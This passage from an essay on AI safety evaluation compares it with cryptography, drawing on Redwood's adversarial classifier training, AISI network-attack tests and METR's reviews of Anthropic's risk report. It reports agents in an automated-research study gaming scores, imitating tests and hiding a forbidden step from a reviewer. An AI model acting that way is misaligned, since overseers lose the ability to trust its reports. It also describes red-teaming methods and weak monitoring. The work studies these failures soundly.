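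Partial breaks, in which cryptographers defeat a weakened version of a cipher, are harder to imitate in AI safety. Each extra round of AES repeats much the same operation, so progress from breaking six rounds to breaking seven gives cryptographers some evidence about how hard eight would be. A more capable AI can differ from a small one in less regular ways, so the small model's good behavior may be little evidence of how close the large one is to failing.

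The last condition is the most serious problem, and designers can't fix it by recruiting more reviewers. People could reasonably treat decades of failed human attacks as evidence about the next human attacker, but they had much less reason to treat them as evidence about Claude. Anyone planning to control superhuman AI has to account for that difference from the start.

Cryptographers cope with this partly by preparing for failure. The review group recommends using the highest security level each application supports, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and building systems so that people can quickly replace a broken scheme. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) similarly argues that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and evolve, rather than on the absence of attacks. Goldwasser is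 a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

If an attacker must break two cryptographic schemes, and each has an independent 10% chance of being broken within ten years, the chance that both are broken in that time is 1%. AI developers can combine safety methods for the same reason, but the calculation is wrong if one loophole defeats both methods. For instance, two methods that each rely on a human judge may both fail against a model that has learned to fool people.

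A flawed AI safety method is also harder to replace than a flawed cryptosystem. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. This will protect new messages, but not old ones that somebody may have recorded. Developers who discover a loophole in a safety method can also switch to another, as long as the AI it was supposed to control hasn't already used the loophole to stop them.

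## How findings change when the searcher gets stronger

Cryptographers knew how many years people had spent attacking a cipher, but not how much a better attacker would change the result. Researchers can sometimes measure that difference by having different searchers examine the same target. If a new tool or model does much better than the earlier searcher, the earlier searcher's failures were weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

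### People with and without a tool

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The researchers tried to build a system that writes stories without ever injuring a character. One language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next. A second model, the classifier, estimates the chance that the new sentence introduces an injury, and blocks the sentence if that chance is above roughly 0.2%. The researchers treated any injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

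The researchers then looked for failures and trained the classifier on them (*adversarial training*). Contractors wrote snippets that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. For the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the rating and suggested replacements for any word, sorted by how far each would lower the rating. The highlighting came from calculations inside the classifier, so the tool gave the contractors some access to the model's internals. The researchers also tried to train a language model as the attacker, without success.

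The average time contractors needed to find a failure depended on both the training and the tool:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to break the classifier, both with and without the tool. But the tool offset most of that gain, since people using it broke the trained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than people without it had needed to break the original.

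These times can be turned into detection probabilities. If failures turn up at a constant rate, and finding one takes m minutes on average, a search of t minutes finds at least one with probability

1 − e^(−t/m).

A 15-minute search of the trained classifier would succeed 29% of the time without the tool and 44% of the time with it. For the original classifier, the figures would be 53% and 68%.

Ordinary testing showed none of this. The researchers also collected about 100,000 new snippets without trying to fool the classifier, and 2,447 of them contained injuries. The original classifier and the fully trained one each missed two of these.

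Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says the team's first announcement was too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a snippet in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10% and would have let it through. This failure was much worse than those the contractors had found with the same tool. They had been told to push the rating as low as possible, so they mostly produced borderline cases, such as a sentence hinting that someone had cut a throat the day before. The times in the table therefore measure how quickly these contractors found mild failures, and a searcher with different ideas may find worse ones.

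The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize the contractors' style without becoming safer in general. Many contractors had found a simple trick and kept using it, and the researchers retrained the model only once while collecting the last set of attacks. If so, the doubled time to find an attack overstates how well the classifier would resist a searcher with a new style. KataGo, the Go program, similarly learned to handle familiar rings but still misjudged new ones.

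Redwood Research had another reason for caution about the result. The classifier could fail by accident whenever it didn't understand a sentence, so a bigger model would probably have done better without any adversarial training. The catastrophes that most worried the team, such as an AI breaking into a data center and feeding its operators false data, take skill. A capable AI can avoid those by not attempting them, which was one of the team's main reasons for optimism. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how searches depend on tools than about whether training can prevent deliberate harm.

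### Three models and one network

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had different AI models attack the same simulated company network, called Zero Energy (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*). The network's designers had considered likely threats, put the design through a security review, and planted no way in. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test measured whether the models could find a way in, not whether they would choose to.

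According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could have applied the rule of three to its 12 failures and concluded, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed in less than about a quarter of attempts. That may well be true of that model, but it did not indicate how well the newer models would do on the same network.

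The tool in Redwood's experiment made a modest difference, while the change of model here made an enormous one. One possible reason is that breaking into a network takes many steps in a row. If an attack has 30 steps and the attacker succeeds at each with probability s, the whole attack succeeds with probability s³⁰:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
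| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

These figures are invented, and a real attacker can often retry a step. But they show how steady progress on single steps could look like a sudden jump in what a searcher can find. A loophole that takes only one step, like the boat's circling in the lagoon, would give more warning.

A cleaner way to compare searchers is an *auditing game*, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. The organizers know the flaw, so they can count how many searchers find it. They can also vary what each searcher may look at, such as the model's internals or its training data. The game measures how well searchers find the kinds of flaws people know how to plant.

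### Forecasting failures from a small test

Another way to predict failures is to extrapolate from a small test to large-scale use. Developers may test a model on a few thousand queries before release, and it may then receive millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for estimating the worst behavior those millions of queries will produce.

For each query, let p be the probability that the model responds in some particular bad way. Testers can often calculate p without ever seeing the response, because a language model assigns a probability to any text it might produce. They convert p into a score,

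s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually high values, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest scores in a large sample follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the one called a Gumbel distribution. The highest score then rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so testers can fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it.

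Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The highest value of p is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in 100 million. So about one query in 1,000 reaches the higher value and about one in 100 reaches the lower. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

| Number of queries | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

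The model would almost certainly behave well throughout the test, but a million queries would probably include one that produced the bad response about a third of the time. Knowing this is much more informative than counting failures in the test, since that count would almost certainly be zero.

The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest p in the test had been one in 100,000, the same calculation would give 6% for a million queries instead of 32%. The paper acknowledges that forecasts based on only ten scores are sensitive to which test queries happen to be chosen.

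In this calculation, only the number of queries grows. They still come from the same source as the test queries, as if many more people of the same kind had started using the model. Someone who writes queries to cause a failure is a different source. Random snippets would hardly ever have contained the exploding-eyes example that Redwood's researcher built word by word in 40 minutes.

A forecaster could treat a stronger searcher as one that sends more queries if it searches in the same way, only faster. This doesn't work if the searcher has a new method, as when Claude Mythos Preview read FFmpeg's code and found a flaw that five million automated tests had missed. To forecast the effect of ability itself, researchers would need to measure the strength of several searchers, test them all on one target, and extend the trend. Even that forecast can be badly wrong, as it would have been for AISI's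 results, where the earlier models had all failed and their trend would have predicted another failure.

### AI systems that repair known failures

If weaker searchers are a poor guide to stronger ones, designers could use the strongest AI systems they have to look for loopholes. There is good evidence that these systems can do safety research when someone has already defined and measured the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems, including deception, caving to a user's mistaken beliefs, and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed and tested ways to train a small model, and shared the results.

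An agent's score came from three to five tests of the same problem. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They then combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. If a method achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on some tests and ignoring another. When the researchers let agents improve on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others.

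The best methods worked on all ten problems, on tests the agents had never seen, and on larger models. They also improved on the original models' behavior on almost all problems in Petri, an audit that generates situations designed to bring out bad behavior and continues them for up to five turns. The Petri results are the best evidence that the improvements were real, because nobody had used those results to choose the methods.

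Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed ideas for seven of the problems. On those seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They found that starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

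In a study about fixing failures such as reward hacking, some agents looked for loopholes in the study's own rules. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer.

In ARC's terms, these agents were builders. People had already done the breaker's work by choosing the ten failures and writing tests for them. Chen and colleagues contrast problems like these with ones that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge.

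### AI systems as critics

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to criticism by asking AI models which of two safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments the researchers were strongly confident in and proposal pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

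They estimated that another researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did little better than chance.

With 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. A model guessing at random would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and if ten models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score that high is roughly one in three. The evidence that any model has this skill is therefore weak. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

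The test's labels record what people prefer, so a model that noticed a fatal flaw the researchers had missed would lose a point for it. The test can therefore show that a model has caught up with people, but not that it has become a better critic than they are. A model could also be good at choosing the more promising proposal but bad at finding loopholes, or the reverse.

Attacks on a network like AISI's are much easier to score than judgments about open-ended proposals, which nobody can check by seeing whether they work. A break-in either works or fails, so an attacker can try many ideas and discard those that fail.

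Suppose an AI lists 1,000 suspected loopholes in a proposal, and ten are real. If people can test each one, they will find the ten real loopholes and lose only the time spent on the 990 false alarms. If they must rely on a judge who is right about each suspicion 60% of the time, the judge will accept six of the real loopholes and 396 of the false ones. A judge who is right 77% of the time will accept about eight real ones and 228 false ones. A stronger searcher may add more real loopholes to the list, but people still can't tell which ones are real without a better way to check.

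frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, suggests giving AI systems the safety work that has a numerical, easily verified result, including auditing games, so that people have more time for the rest. One of the problems that frmsaul considers harder to score is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Designers can make some criticism checkable by stating their proposals more exactly. ARC's rules required a breaker to describe a reporter giving an unambiguously wrong answer about something concrete, and an AI could work under the same rules. It could also look for errors in the theorems about debate, where people can verify a mistake once someone points it out. People would still have to judge whether a real system meets the theorems' conditions.

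### A low risk that depends on limited capabilities

Developers already rely on claims about what their models can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. This is the first claim in the report's argument that misalignment is unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

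In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

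Jurkovic and colleagues' review was a fairly light search, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

Their reasoning relies on the premise about coverage. Suppose that a dangerous loophole exists, that a model has a 5% chance of being able to find and use it, and that it would do so 40% of the time if it could. The risk is

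0.05 × 0.40 = 2%.

If a stronger model has a 90% chance of being able to find and use the same loophole, the risk is 36%, even though its motives are no worse.

Developers who rely on a model having limited capabilities also need to know the upper limit of those capabilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. METR did see the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research. Using other evidence as well, it judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

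METR had access to much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

One limitation Anthropic lists is that relevant abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, one model's failure to exploit a loophole will be weak evidence that the next model will fail too. Developers of a stronger model will have to show again that it can't do serious harm. If they can't show this, they will need much better evidence about its motives and their safeguards than METR found in Anthropic's report.
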